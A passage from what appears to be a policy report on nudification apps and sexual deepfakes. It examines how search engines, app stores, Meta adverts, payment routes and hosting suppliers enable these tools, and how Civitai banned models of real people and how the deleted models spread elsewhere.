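Louk also describes a concern that platforms may remove lawful pictures. The Act protects a platform that removes material in good faith, even wrongly, but offers no such protection for refusing a removal request. A cautious platform will therefore tend to remove material before checking whether the request is valid, if it checks at all.

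#### Search results that outlast the site

Shultz and colleagues used Google to search 200 websites for the 720 members of the European Parliament, to see what remains after a removal. They ran the searches between 26 and 30 September 2026 and sorted the results by what was still there. Fifty members, 46 of them women, had at least one result. Eight, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online.

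Google also still listed pages from domains that had been removed, for example through a seizure, in its results for 26 members. Domains from the June seizure appeared in results for ten members nearly four months later, and the New York domains also appeared for ten.

A listing like this is less harmful than a picture that remains online, because the page it links to is gone, but it can still connect a politician's name with a pornographic site. Shultz and colleagues searched only within the 200 sites, so their figures don't measure how prominently these results appear when someone searches for a member's name alone.

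They want search engines to automatically drop every result for a domain once the authorities have seized it. This seems a modest demand, because the authorities have already decided that the domain should go. The right to erasure in EU data protection law is a poor substitute, since it applies to only one person and one web address at a time.

### What would count as success

Closed sites are easy to count and publicize, but their number can rise along with the number of victims. An operator with five domains can lose three and keep most of its customers. Shultz and colleagues propose judging policy by how much abuse it prevents instead of by the number of takedowns.

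Total traffic to nudification sites is a better measure than the number of sites closed, if it includes replacement sites and is compared with traffic in countries that took no action. It would still miss people who switched to a chatbot, a forum volunteer or a model on their own computer, and it would count visits that produced no picture.

Complaints measure the harm more directly but are difficult to interpret. In the 18 months before September 2025, eSafety received more than twice as many reports of altered intimate images from under-18s as in the previous seven years combined. Nudification apps barely existed for most of those seven years, so some of the increase must be real. But publicising a complaints service also increases complaints, so a successful campaign could make the figures look worse.

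The most direct method is to ask a representative sample of people the same questions every year. Mantzarlis cites a survey for UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which estimated that 1.2 million children across 11 countries had been targeted with sexual deepfakes, including one child in 25 in some of those countries. A national government could afford to survey the roughly 5,300 children needed in each round to detect a fall from 4 per cent to 3 per cent, assuming a simple random sample, a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real change.

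Such a survey would count only children who know that someone made a picture of them. Asking teenagers anonymously whether they have made one would also reveal some pictures that the targets never discovered, although not everyone would admit it.

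## App stores, search engines, adverts and payments

An operator can hide behind a false name and a rented address, but customers still have to find the tool and pay for it. Most operators depend on large, identifiable companies for this, such as Google, Apple, Meta and the card networks. Many of these companies' rules already ban the tools. How much they could achieve by enforcing those rules depends on how many customers find or pay for the tools through them, and on what those customers would do if one route closed.

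### How visitors reach the sites

The most detailed traffic figures come from ISD's study of 181 sites. ISD searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for words such as "nudify" and "undress", followed links from the sites it found, and collected more links from social media posts. It then checked by hand that each site offered to make sexualised images. The list includes dedicated undressing sites, face-swap tools, clothes changers and general image editors with weak safeguards.

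The visitor numbers are estimates from SimilarWeb, a company that models web traffic, which had no data for 21 of the sites. The rest together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, including more than 9 million at the largest site. The actual number of people is probably lower, because someone who visited three sites would normally be counted three times.

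For the ten most-visited sites, ISD also looked at where visits came from over three months, from December to February.

| Route | Visits | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct (a typed address or a bookmark, for example) | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display adverts | 4.4 million | 2.7% |
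| All routes | 161 million | 100% |

Suppose that every search engine, linking website, social network and advertising company cut these ten sites off completely. Only the direct visits would remain:

$$\frac{161 - 84.5}{161} \approx 47.5\%$$

The measure would therefore touch at most 47.5 per cent of recorded visits, and search engines acting alone would touch about 25 per cent.

These percentages may understate the effect, because direct visitors first heard of the site somewhere. Someone who finds a site through Google and then returns nine times from a bookmark adds one search visit and nine direct ones, though all ten began with the search. A simple model shows how much this could matter. If a site gains *N* new users a month and a share *r* of its users return the next month, its audience settles at

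$$A = \frac{N}{1-r}$$

If closing some routes then removes a share *c* of the newcomers, the audience after *m* months is

$$A_m = A\left[(1-c) + c\,r^m\right]$$

If half of users return each month and the number of newcomers halves, the audience falls to 75 per cent of its old size after one month and 56 per cent after three, and it approaches 50 per cent. The formula doesn't include the share of direct visits. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any site that keeps losing customers and has to replace them.

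The 47.5 per cent figure could also overstate the effect, because users can find these sites in other ways. People who search Google for a site by name can probably guess its address if Google stops listing it, and people looking for any such tool can try another search engine or ask on a forum. The ten largest sites may also have more regular customers than small sites, which would make them less dependent on search.

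Unlike traffic data, a survey could show which error is larger. It would ask people who have made such images where they first heard of the tool and what they would have done without it. The survey would have to be large, because few people will admit to making such an image. If one teenager in fifty admitted it, a survey of 5,000 teenagers would find about 100, enough to estimate the share who came through an app store to within about ten percentage points.

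### Search results and paid recommendations

ISD searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for terms related to nudification apps, and all three returned links to the tools on the first page. Many of the top results were articles recommending particular apps or Telegram bots (automated accounts on the messaging service). Some of these articles were on unrelated websites, including a crochet site.

Such articles probably account for some of the 26 million visits from other websites. If so, many people could still reach the tools through the articles if a search engine removed only the tools from its results, while removing the articles would reduce both search visits and referrals.

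At least 12 of the 181 sites had pages for affiliates, who promote the tools and earn a commission for each paying customer they send. One site claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions, at rates of up to 40 per cent. If that is true, affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. The site has a reason to exaggerate, since it uses the figure to recruit more affiliates. Even so, commissions give affiliates a reason to write another article when Google drops the first.

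Some TikTok users said they received free credits for each video they posted about a nudification tool. On X, 3,674 accounts linked to a single tool in more than 7,000 posts between November 2025 and April 2026, and many of the posts had identical text. YouTube sent the ten largest nudification sites more visitors than any other social network, about 1.8 million in three months, compared with 1.3 million from X. ISD found YouTube videos that promoted particular tools and explained how to get discount codes, although YouTube's rules forbid links to sexually explicit sites.

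ISD also asked six chatbots for a list of nudification apps, and all six refused. They included Gemini and Copilot, made by Google and Microsoft, which run two of the search engines that linked to the tools on the first page of results. The test used one blunt request, so it doesn't show how the chatbots would handle a less obvious one. Search requests are harder to judge, because the same words can come from a reporter, a worried parent or a girl who has found a fake picture of herself. A search engine can still rank news and advice above a list of the "best" undressing apps.

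In August 2025, California's attorney general announced that he and 47 other attorneys general had written to search and payment companies to ask what they were doing about sexual deepfakes (*Attorney General Bonta to Companies*, 2025). Nudification tools were still easy to find when ISD searched months later.

### What the app stores remove

An app store controls more of the route to a nudification app than a search engine does. It decides whether to list an app, shows it in search results, sells adverts for it and usually collects the customer's payment.

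Apple and Google both prohibit apps that undress people. But in *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published in January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates technology companies, reported 55 apps that could do this in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. There were 64 different apps in total, 38 of them in both stores. The researchers tested many of the apps on computer-generated pictures of women, using only free features, and judged some others by the ready-made effects they displayed.

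The 64 apps had over 705 million downloads and $117 million in lifetime revenue. Most offered ordinary features such as talking avatars and joke face swaps, so the downloads indicate how many people had access to such an app, not how many used one to create nude images. The stores take up to 30 per cent of in-app purchases, so their share was at most about $35 million, and part of that came from harmless uses. Apple said it removed 28 of the apps, and Google removed 31.

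*Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, the Tech Transparency Project's follow-up in April, reports tests of the top ten results for seven search terms in each store. In Apple's store, 18 of 46 apps could show a woman nude or scantily dressed, and in Google's, 20 of 49 could. Four of the seven terms were "deepfake", "adult AI", "face swap" and "AI NSFW", so the rate of about 40 per cent applies to searches for this kind of content, not to image apps in general. The counts also include apps that would only show the woman in a bikini.

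In three of the searches, Apple had sold the top place to an app that could undress people. Both stores also suggested search terms that led to more such apps, and 31 of the apps had age ratings that made them available to minors. After the group and Bloomberg sent the companies the findings, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. The stores removed these apps only after outsiders had reported them, which suggests that their own reviews had not tested whether apps could undress people.

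Some developers fixed their apps and kept them in the store. At least three apps that had produced nudity in January no longer did so when the researchers tried again, though all three would still put the woman in a bikini. This is an improvement, and it roughly matches what the EU's ban requires, which doesn't cover bikini pictures, but it would probably not satisfy Minnesota's suspended law.

In another case, both the developer and the model's supplier contributed to the problem. An app that sent its pictures to xAI's Grok model produced a topless image, while Grok's own apps blocked attempts to undress women. The developer said he had not known that Grok could make such content, and tightened the moderation settings. xAI also ran the model for other companies' apps, so it could evidently have been stricter with their requests.

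#### Apps that don't advertise the feature

ISD searched both stores for common nudification terms in March 2026 and found numerous apps. The same searches in June returned none. ISD concludes that both companies had acted against apps openly marketed for undressing. That seems right, but the empty results don't show how many apps had been removed. TechSpot reports that Google has restricted search terms such as "nudify", which would also leave the results empty if the apps were still there under other names.

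Some nudification apps were still in the stores in July, when San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google demands over 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*, the apps were broadly advertised as face-swapping tools. The city told the companies to remove the apps, stop processing payments for their developers and carry out regular reviews to catch replacements. It gave the companies 28 days to explain how they would comply and threatened penalties of at least $25,000 per violation.

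Google said it had removed all five of its apps and had suspended hundreds of others with nudification features. Apple said it had removed three and was closing their developers' accounts. Closing an account is more useful than removing one app, because the developer then needs a new identity to return.

Searching app descriptions for suspicious words misses apps whose descriptions contain none. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, measured how common such apps are. They collected 420 apps by searching both stores for "face swap", and 155 of these worked and let a user combine any two still pictures. In each of these, they tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using four pairs of software-generated pictures that showed men and women with light and dark skin.

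| Result | Apple | Google | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made all four nude face swaps | 68 of 85 (80%) | 41 of 70 (59%) | 109 of 155 (70%) |
| Refused some of them | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Refused all four | 10 | 20 | 30 |

None of the apps was advertised as a nudification tool, and an app's stated purpose didn't predict whether it would produce explicit images. Popular apps were no safer than obscure ones. A few displayed warnings against explicit material but produced it anyway.

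The 70 per cent applies to the apps the researchers could test. Even if every other app on their list was harmless, the 109 would still be about a quarter of the 420. The test was also easy to pass, since one of the two uploaded pictures was openly nude and a standard nudity filter should recognise that. An app that blocks nude uploads might still undress a clothed person when asked, so the 30 apps that refused are not necessarily safe.

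Daffalla and colleagues suggest that Google's policy may explain some of the difference between the stores. Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, whereas Apple had no specific rule about this. If they are right, the rule helps, though more than half of the tested Android apps still failed.

Both companies could run much the same test before approving an app. It takes a few minutes and doesn't require judging the developer's motives. But many of these apps send pictures to a server that the store doesn't control, so a developer could pass the test and then switch off the filter. The store would have to repeat the test, which is why San Francisco's demand for regular reviews matters more than the removal of 13 apps.

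EPIC, an American privacy organisation, joined a coalition of 55 groups that asked state attorneys general in May to take Apple and Google to court (EPIC, 2026). The groups argue that the app stores drive the abuse and profit from it. The claim about profit is easy to support because the stores take a commission. It is harder to prove that the stores drive the abuse, because nobody has published figures on how many of the apps' customers came to undress someone.

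### Adverts on Facebook and Instagram

Display adverts brought in only 2.7 per cent of visits to the ten largest sites. But adverts reach people who weren't looking for a nudification tool, which search results mostly don't, so an advert can give a teenager the idea of using one as well as the link. The web figures also leave out adverts that lead to an app store, since those customers never visit a site.

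Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans adverts for these tools. ISD found in Meta's public advert archive that one advert for a nudification tool had run over 600 times between April and July 2025. Meta removed some copies, but others appear to have run for months.

Meta began its own campaign against nudification apps during those months. In June, it announced in *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) that it was suing a Hong Kong company that ran a network of them. Meta also said that it blocks links to such websites and hides results for searches such as "undress". It is suing to stop the company from advertising on Meta's platforms, so winning would not close the apps.

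According to Particle.news' *Meta Sues Joy Timeline HK for Running 87,000 ‘Nudify’ App Ads*, Meta alleges that Joy Timeline HK placed more than 87,000 adverts through at least 170 business accounts and 135 Facebook pages. Meta says the company kept changing domain names and used harmless pictures to get past its checks. Indicator found just over 25,000 adverts for all nudification tools on Meta's platforms in 2025. The periods may differ, but if one company placed more than three times as many as that, outside investigators are seeing only a small part of the total.

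The adverts continued after the lawsuit. Indicator counted at least 9,156 adverts for 11 tools in the autumn of 2025. In a later audit, it found 11,336 that had run since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7 per cent of them, but that figure overstates the benefit, because people have already seen an advert that is removed after a week. The number of people who saw each advert before its removal would be a much better measure.

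Of the 11,336 adverts, 5,909 promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Checking new adverts against a list of known offenders could have stopped about half of them without any new technology, though the rest would have needed better detection. Meta told Indicator that criminals were adapting their tactics to get round its moderation. That is surely true of some advertisers, but it doesn't explain why Meta kept accepting known ones.

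#### The agency between the advertiser and Meta

Part of the answer may be how Meta sells adverts in China. Facebook is blocked there, but Chinese companies can advertise to people abroad, and nearly all do so through eleven agencies that Meta has chosen. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads*, from July 2026, traced thousands of adverts to one of these agencies, GatherOne. The researchers could do this because EU law requires platforms to disclose who paid for an advert.

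The researchers found 210 Facebook pages that named GatherOne and had run 30,800 adverts for face-swap and other AI apps. Forty-three of these pages had run more than 7,600 adverts for apps that the researchers had confirmed could put women into nude, bikini or pornographic pictures. Meta had removed adverts from 179 of the 210 pages for breaking its rules on sexual content, but at least two dozen pages kept advertising afterwards.

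The group cites a Reuters investigation that found Meta exempts its Chinese agencies' accounts from some immediate enforcement when its automated systems flag an advert. The investigation also reported an internal estimate that about 19 per cent of Meta's Chinese revenue, or more than $3 billion, came from adverts for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Nudification adverts can be only a small part of that, but the estimate suggests that stricter checks on the agencies would also cost Meta a good deal of money from other advertisers.

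After the report came out, GatherOne said it had stopped accepting new advertising accounts for nudification, face-swap and AI girlfriend services. One agency can therefore block a route to advertising that many small developers use, though they can apply to the other ten agencies.

Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project found 332 adverts containing CSAM on Meta's platforms in 2026. Some of the CSAM was made from photographs of real children. Many of the adverts promoted nudification apps, and Meta took days to remove such adverts.

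### How operators get paid

ISD scanned the 181 sites for the names and logos of payment companies. It found Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 25, PayPal on 20, Visa on 19 and Mastercard on 14. Some of the Square matches may be false, because an image tool has other reasons to use the word "square". A name or logo also doesn't prove that the company handles the site's payments, and ISD found no evidence that these companies knew about the sites.

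The researchers followed the payment pages of 28 of the busier sites to see where the money went. On some, a "pay by card" button led to a cryptocurrency intermediary. The customer enters card details on a familiar-looking page, and the intermediary pays the operator in cryptocurrency. The customer doesn't need a cryptocurrency account, and the card company may have no direct relationship with the operator.

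Another payment method is Telegram Stars, the messaging service's own currency. Customers buy Stars through Apple's or Google's app store and spend them inside Telegram. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Stars, and many nudification bots on Telegram take only Stars or other in-app payments. Apple's and Google's payment systems therefore help to fund the bots, even though both companies ban nudification apps from their stores.

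One site with more than a million monthly visitors accepted 12 cryptocurrencies and recruited "dealers" through a public Google form. Dealers took customers' payments through personal accounts on services such as Venmo or Revolut, presumably kept a share, and forwarded the rest. The site offered them $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

What a payment company can detect depends on the route.

| Route | What the payment company can see | What it can easily miss |
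| --- | --- | --- |
| Card payment straight to the operator | The merchant's name, stated business, website and disputed payments | A false description of the business |
| Card payment through a cryptocurrency intermediary | A payment to the intermediary | Which site receives the cryptocurrency |
| Telegram Stars | Apple or Google sees someone buy Stars | Which bot the customer later pays |
| Transfer to a dealer | A payment between two private accounts | The dealer's arrangement with the site |

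The payment company can't see the photograph on any of these routes, so it can't know whether the woman in it agreed. It has to decide whether to serve the whole business instead of judging each payment. That decision is easy for a site that advertises undressing but much harder for a general image editor, where a cautious processor may cut off lawful customers as well. The model hub Civitai faced this problem when its card processors objected to its content.

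A payment processor that checks its merchants can still be misled about who they are. One of the busiest sites had a company in England, partly at a residential address in Norwich, and another in Belize, while its terms of service specified Estonian law. The company that collected the money was separate from the one that provided the service, so on paper it could look like any small British software business.

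Telegram is in the best position to stop payments in Stars, because it runs the currency and hosts the bots. Apple could refuse to sell Stars, but that would also stop people from buying harmless things with them. According to a 2024 Wired investigation that ISD cites, Telegram seemed to remove nudification bots only after journalists alerted it, and new ones soon replaced them. Some bots' descriptions include where customers can go if the bot disappears.

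These workarounds show that operators can survive without an ordinary card account, but they also suggest that losing one reduces their income. An operator who could earn as much from cryptocurrency alone would have no reason to pay an intermediary for a card payment button or to recruit dealers. Each extra step probably loses some customers, especially those who only want a $1 picture, but only the operators know how many.

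### Suppliers that serve many sites

The sites also share technical suppliers. Cloudflare and the web host Vercel together served nearly three-quarters of the 181 sites, most of which use Cloudflare. The registrar Namecheap had sold 65 of the domain names.

Cloudflare's service sits between a website and its visitors, where it speeds up delivery, absorbs attacks and usually hides the server's address. If Cloudflare dropped a site, the server would still exist, but the operator would have to find a replacement service and might expose the address in the meantime. An investigator or hosting company could then act on it. ISD notes that the software most of these sites use makes them easy to move, so a supplier acting alone would mostly cause a delay.

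Suppliers can see connections between sites that are hidden from the public. Registration records hid the owners of 144 domains, so the researchers looked for indirect signs of common ownership. They found 12 groups of sites with identical icons, and in one case nine domains with the same icon at a single internet address. A shared address alone is weak evidence, because many unrelated customers can use the same hosting service, but a shared address and an identical icon together are fairly convincing. A registrar or payment company could check for common ownership directly by looking for accounts with the same contact or bank details.

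This would make spare domains less useful to operators. An operator can move customers to its other sites if a supplier closes only the one named in a complaint, but it has to rebuild them all elsewhere if the supplier closes every account it holds. Suppliers would need to let customers appeal, since a mistaken match could take an innocent business offline.

### Comparing the audience in 2023 and 2026

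In 2023 the research company Graphika found that 34 providers of synthetic NCII had more than 24 million unique visitors in one month. ISD's figure for 2026 is 40.1 million a month, about two-thirds higher. But the average per provider was nearly two-thirds lower, at about 250,000 for the sites with data in 2026, compared with about 700,000 in 2023.

Neither conclusion is reliable. ISD's list is more than five times as long, and a longer list normally includes more small sites, which raises the total and lowers the average. ISD's list also includes face-swap tools and editors that people use for other purposes. Graphika counted providers and ISD counted websites, and one provider can run several websites. ISD's method may therefore count a person twice if they visit two sites run by the same provider, while a count by provider would count them once.

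Visit counts also don't show how many people use these sites, because one person can visit many times. ISD's ten largest sites averaged about 54 million visits a month in the winter of 2025–26. Indicator's figure for ten of the top sites it tracks was just over 10 million in October 2025. The audience can't have grown fivefold in a few weeks, so the two lists must differ a great deal.

To measure the trend reliably, researchers would need to use the same rule for choosing sites each year, the same company's estimates and the same unit. They could still calculate part of the trend by taking the 34 largest dedicated providers in 2026, combining sites with the same owner and comparing their visitors with Graphika's total. This comparison would still leave out phone apps and Telegram bots.

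## Civitai's rules on models of real people

Civitai, a model hub that opened in November 2022, gives people the files to make their own pictures, while nudification sites and apps sell finished ones. At the end of 2024 it hosted more than 30,000 models of real people, nearly all of them women. It banned all such models in May 2025, the same week it lost its card processor.

Most of the files on Civitai are adapters. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 221,304 of them in January 2025, compared with 9,948 complete models. Once someone has made an adapter, others can download it. Civitai also ran a generator on its own servers, where people without a suitable graphics card could make pictures and pay in Buzz, the site's currency. In November 2024 the site had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million monthly visitors, according to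 Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*.

### What the download counts show

*Deepfakes on Demand*, by Hawkins and colleagues, is the most detailed count from before the ban. It is based on metadata, meaning each file's name, tags, description and download numbers.

Researchers first collected every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024, users had downloaded these 34,439 models 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 downloads each. The study covers two hubs, but these totals come from Civitai alone. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when the Flux base model came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted a single celebrity model, while one account had posted 975.

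To compare Civitai with Hugging Face, the researchers then searched both hubs for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names. They dropped the least-used models and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion versions checked | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Those that depict a real person | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
| Flux versions checked | 1,286 | 3,072 |
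| Those that depict a real person | 186 (14.5%) | 1,085 (35%) |

The finding that 96 per cent of such models target women comes from this smaller, hand-labelled group of about 2,080. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 97 depict women, one depicts a man and two depict mixed groups. Most of these women were actors or musicians, and 14 performed in pornography.

Uploaders used the word "celebrity" loosely. At least one person with that tag had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, which shows that people made adapters of little-known targets, but not how often. Wagner and Cetinic tried to identify everyone whose likeness Civitai itself had flagged. They asked three language models who each adapter depicted and kept the names on which at least two agreed, which gave them 8,243 people. Language models rarely recognise someone without a public record, so private people are mostly missing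 from that list.

None of these figures measures how many files people used to make sexual images. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, and hubs can't monitor what users do on their own computers. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one user may download fifty adapters and use none while another makes thousands of images with one.

The tags don't establish whether the celebrity models were made for sexual pictures either. Only 77 were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work), but Civitai forbade sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a good reason not to advertise that use. The vaguer tag "sexy" appeared on 4,998. Some makers were more open in their descriptions. One, whose adapter depicted an adult performer, wrote that its results were mostly explicit because it had been trained on explicit pictures.

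### From rules about pictures to a ban on files

Civitai's early rules covered what appeared on the site. They prohibited sexual or suggestive depictions of real people, and anyone could ask Civitai to remove their likeness. But the rules didn't clearly require a real person's consent before someone uploaded an adapter of them. An adapter of an actress was allowed as long as the sample pictures on its page weren't sexual or suggestive, regardless of what users made with it on their own computers. Hawkins and colleagues call this a loophole. It was a large one, because people download adapters to make their own pictures.

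In late 2023 Civitai introduced bounties, which let users offer Buzz for a model or picture they wanted. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that at least one bounty targeted a private person with no significant online presence. After another 404 Media investigation, Civitai stopped users of its own generator from combining celebrities' names with sexual terms, according to the outlet's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. The restriction did not affect adapters that people downloaded.

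Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 Civitai bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and found 323 that asked for a real person, 289 of them for a woman. Civitai put a notice on some of these pages saying it allowed only decent, non-commercial pictures. The notice appeared on 86 per cent of the requests without explicit content but on only 14 of the 24 explicit ones, where it mattered more. Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but the requests continued. The ban should have been one of its easier rules to enforce, because nobody can fulfil a bounty that doesn't describe the person.

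Civitai made its larger changes in the spring of 2025. On 23 April it banned several kinds of sexual content, including depictions of incest. It also stopped creators from earning money with likenesses of real people and made those likenesses harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes these steps to pressure from payment processors.

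On 19 May 2025, Civitai announced that it would stop taking card payments on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. In its 22 May notice, *Policy Update* (2025), it announced the removal of all models and images of real people. The ban covers both celebrities and private individuals, and it applies even to pictures suitable for children.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models under the new rule, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That figure is plausible. At December's upload rate, the 34,439 models tagged as celebrities would have grown to about 46,000 by the end of May, and some models of real people didn't carry that tag.

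On 24 July 2025 Civitai blocked visitors from the United Kingdom. A forum post, *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, reproduces its explanation, which cites the Online Safety Act's biometric age checks, complex risk assessments and personal liability for staff. The block was therefore a response to the burden of complying with British law and had little to do with likenesses, which Civitai had already banned. It shut out lawful users too, and it doesn't stop someone abroad from making an adapter of a British woman.

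Model hubs now normally prohibit or restrict models of real people in their published rules. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, compared the rules of seven hubs, including Civitai and Hugging Face, and found that all seven do so.

### Why the card processor succeeded

Journalists and researchers could embarrass Civitai, but they couldn't cut off its income or impose a deadline. Without card payments, users could no longer buy Buzz or start new memberships. Civitai wrote in its May notice that it had to remove content depicting real people within the week to continue talks with specialist payment companies.

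A payment company can decline a customer that looks risky without having to connect a particular adapter with an illegal image, as a prosecutor would. This may explain why Civitai's ban is so broad, since a payment company can check whether a site hosts models of real people much more easily than it can check what users do with them.

The law may also have contributed. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, reports that Civitai also cited new rules in the United States and Europe. The Take It Down Act had become law three days before the notice, but it covers published images, not adapters, so it can hardly explain the one-week deadline.

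Payment companies are not dependable regulators, though. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* criticised Stripe long before 2025 for serving sites such as Civitai while refusing customers in the adult industry. Pressure from payment processors in 2025 also led Civitai to ban fetish content involving no real person, so they evidently cared about more than consent.

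Payment processors also influenced Tensor.Art, a rival hub to which many Civitai users had moved their models. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that pressure from the processors led Tensor.Art to announce "temporary" restrictions on pornographic and celebrity models in July 2025.

Adapter makers had much less money at stake. The celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted had earned about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents each. Bounties paid more, about $5 or $6 on average, but there were few of them. Most makers were evidently not motivated by money, so cutting off payments gave them little reason to stop.

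### Where the files went

Volunteers began to organise copies of the models on Discord, a chat service, in early May 2025, before Civitai had announced the full ban. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, under names that revealed nothing about their content. Users could identify the files through a separate archive site. The copies are about a tenth of the 50,000 deleted models, but that is a minimum, because it includes only those a reporter could trace.

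Wang and colleagues later studied 8,318 models on an archive that links to copies on other hubs. They included only models openly advertised for a purpose that hubs forbid, most often sexual content. Civitai had removed 997 of them, or 12 per cent, but all of these were still available elsewhere.

This is far below the 63 per cent that Cui and colleagues found among models shared through archive links on an anonymous forum. But forum users have most reason to link to an archive when the original is gone, so deleted files make up a larger share of their links than of the archive as a whole. Wang and colleagues found their models by keyword search, which doesn't favour deleted ones in the same way.

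Wang and colleagues also found that 79 per cent of the harmful models that appeared on the archive in April 2025 arrived on the 24th, the day after Civitai first tightened its rules. They describe this as a migration away from Civitai. But the number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, which suggests that the makers stayed. It seems more likely that a few archivists copied files in bulk in case Civitai tightened its rules further.

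These archivists, and anyone else who wanted a particular adapter, had a month between the first restrictions in April and the ban in May to save it. Civitai could have closed public downloads in April and still let uploaders retrieve their own files, as it did for a short period in May before deleting them. Nobody can say how many copies exist on private drives and in private groups, because they leave no public record.

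### What removal changes

With almost 15 million downloads before the ban, Civitai could not have undone much of the earlier distribution even if every archive had closed.

Removal makes the files harder to find and use. Before the ban, someone could search a very popular site for an actress's name, compare sample pictures and download an adapter within a minute. Now they have to know that an archive exists, and it may not have the adapter. Maiberg expected the ban to make non-consensual pornography significantly harder to produce, "at least temporarily".

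The effect could grow over time because an adapter normally works only with the base model it was trained for, or a close relative. When Flux came out, people had to make new adapters for it, and by December 2024, 44 per cent of new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people. Archives preserve only existing adapters, so someone has to make the new ones. Civitai used to encourage that work with tips and a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models. Makers now have less reason to update an adapter when a better base model appears. Counting the adapters of real people for base models released since May 2025 would show whether the supply has fallen.

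Famous women probably benefit most from the ban. Cui and colleagues found 864 explicit adapters of particular people through the forum's links, and 98.6 per cent of them depicted female celebrities. The ban does much less for private people, because someone with an editing model can make a fake nude of a classmate without an adapter.

The rules also don't cover adapters that add nudity without depicting anyone in particular. Wagner and Cetinic found one whose name openly referred to nudification among the 30 most downloaded on Civitai, with 363,000 downloads. Other companies can also restore some of the lost convenience by running models themselves, so that customers don't need to download anything. Two firms that do this for other developers offered 3,930 of the harmful models in the study by Wang and colleagues, most of them originally from Civitai.

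### How a hub can recognise a model of a real person

The simplest way to find models of real people is to read names and tags, which works while uploaders want people to find their models. Once a hub bans these models, uploaders have a reason to leave the name out. A keyword search can also miss models of real people or flag harmless ones. Wang and colleagues found only 935 models of real people across eight hubs, partly because an adapter titled with just an actress's name would not match most of their keywords. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that people often use as code for abusive models, and found more than 29,000 models. Their words included "realistic" and "girl", so many of those models must be harmless.

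A hub can also compare the faces in sample pictures with a collection of photographs of well-known people. This misses private individuals, who are not in the collection, and it fails if the page has no pictures. Eighty per cent of the Hugging Face repositories that stored files for the archive had an empty description page or none.

The hub could instead generate some portraits with the adapter. That takes computing power for every upload, and many adapters work fully only with particular trigger words, which the hub may not know. Even with a perfect portrait, a moderator usually can't tell a real private person from an invented one. The woman could recognize herself, but she would first have to discover that the adapter exists.

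Matching works much better for files that a hub has already removed. Civitai identifies each file by its SHA-256 hash, a 64-character string computed from the file's contents, so renaming a file doesn't change its hash. Wagner and Cetinic had kept a list of the deleted models with their hashes, and 404 Media used their data to trace the copies on Hugging Face. A hub could surely do this faster and more completely, since it has direct access to its own storage.

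Wang and colleagues propose that hubs share the hashes of models that break their rules. A hub could then block known files without receiving them. But a hash matches only an exact copy, so it would miss a new adapter of the same person or an old file that had been changed at all.

Checking accounts as well as files would help catch new adapters. Only 424 accounts had uploaded the 3,820 archived files that Wang and colleagues traced to Hugging Face. People who upload one banned file have often uploaded others, so a match could prompt a review of everything the account has posted. People can open new accounts, but they would have to upload hundreds of files again.

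### Adapters with a lawful purpose

A ban on every likeness removes some models that harm nobody. Two of the deleted models that reappeared on Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin, and people could use them to mock him. An actor might want an adapter of himself, and a film-maker might have the written consent of everyone in the cast. Civitai's rule makes no exception for these cases. It also covers finished pictures, so Civitai could remove a harmless cartoon of a recognisable politician.

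The number of models made for satire is unknown, but satire was clearly not the site's main use, since few of the popular celebrity models depicted politicians. Satirists and abusers can both still train an adapter at home or use an editing model, which reduces the ban's benefit as well as its harm to satire.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hubs could ask for evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person. A written statement from the uploader wouldn't be enough. Ghosh and colleagues describe a bounty request that other users questioned. Its author only then said that the woman in the pictures was his wife, and nobody could check whether that was true or whether she had agreed.

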